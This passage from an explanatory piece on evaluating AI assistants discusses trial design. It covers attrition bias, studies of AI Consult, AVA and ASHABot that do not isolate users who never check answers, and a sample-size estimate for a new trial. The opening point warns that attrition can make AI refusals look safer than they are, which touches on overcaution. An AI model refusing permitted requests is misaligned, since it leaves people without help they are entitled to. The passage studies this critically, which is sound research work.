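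- One version loses more people than the other. If users who meet a refusal are less likely to answer the follow-up question, the refusals will look safer than they are.

### People who never check

Neither study of AI Consult isolates clinicians who never check. The researchers recorded whether clinicians acted on an alert, but clinicians can do that with or without first looking at a guideline. The field studies of AVA and ASHABot and the experiments with browser warnings don't isolate people who never check either.

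AI Consult also differs from an ordinary assistant in that it reviews a decision the clinician has already made, so the tool does some of the checking. A clinician who never consults a reference can still benefit by acting on a correct alert. A person who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually has no decision of their own for it to review, so the trial's results don't apply to them.

A company that already keeps logs could run the missing trial by labelling users before its next release according to whether they check answers. It would need a larger sample, because only some users don't check. If 60% had checked nothing in the previous month, the company would have to enrol about 29,500 people per version to get 17,700 who don't check.
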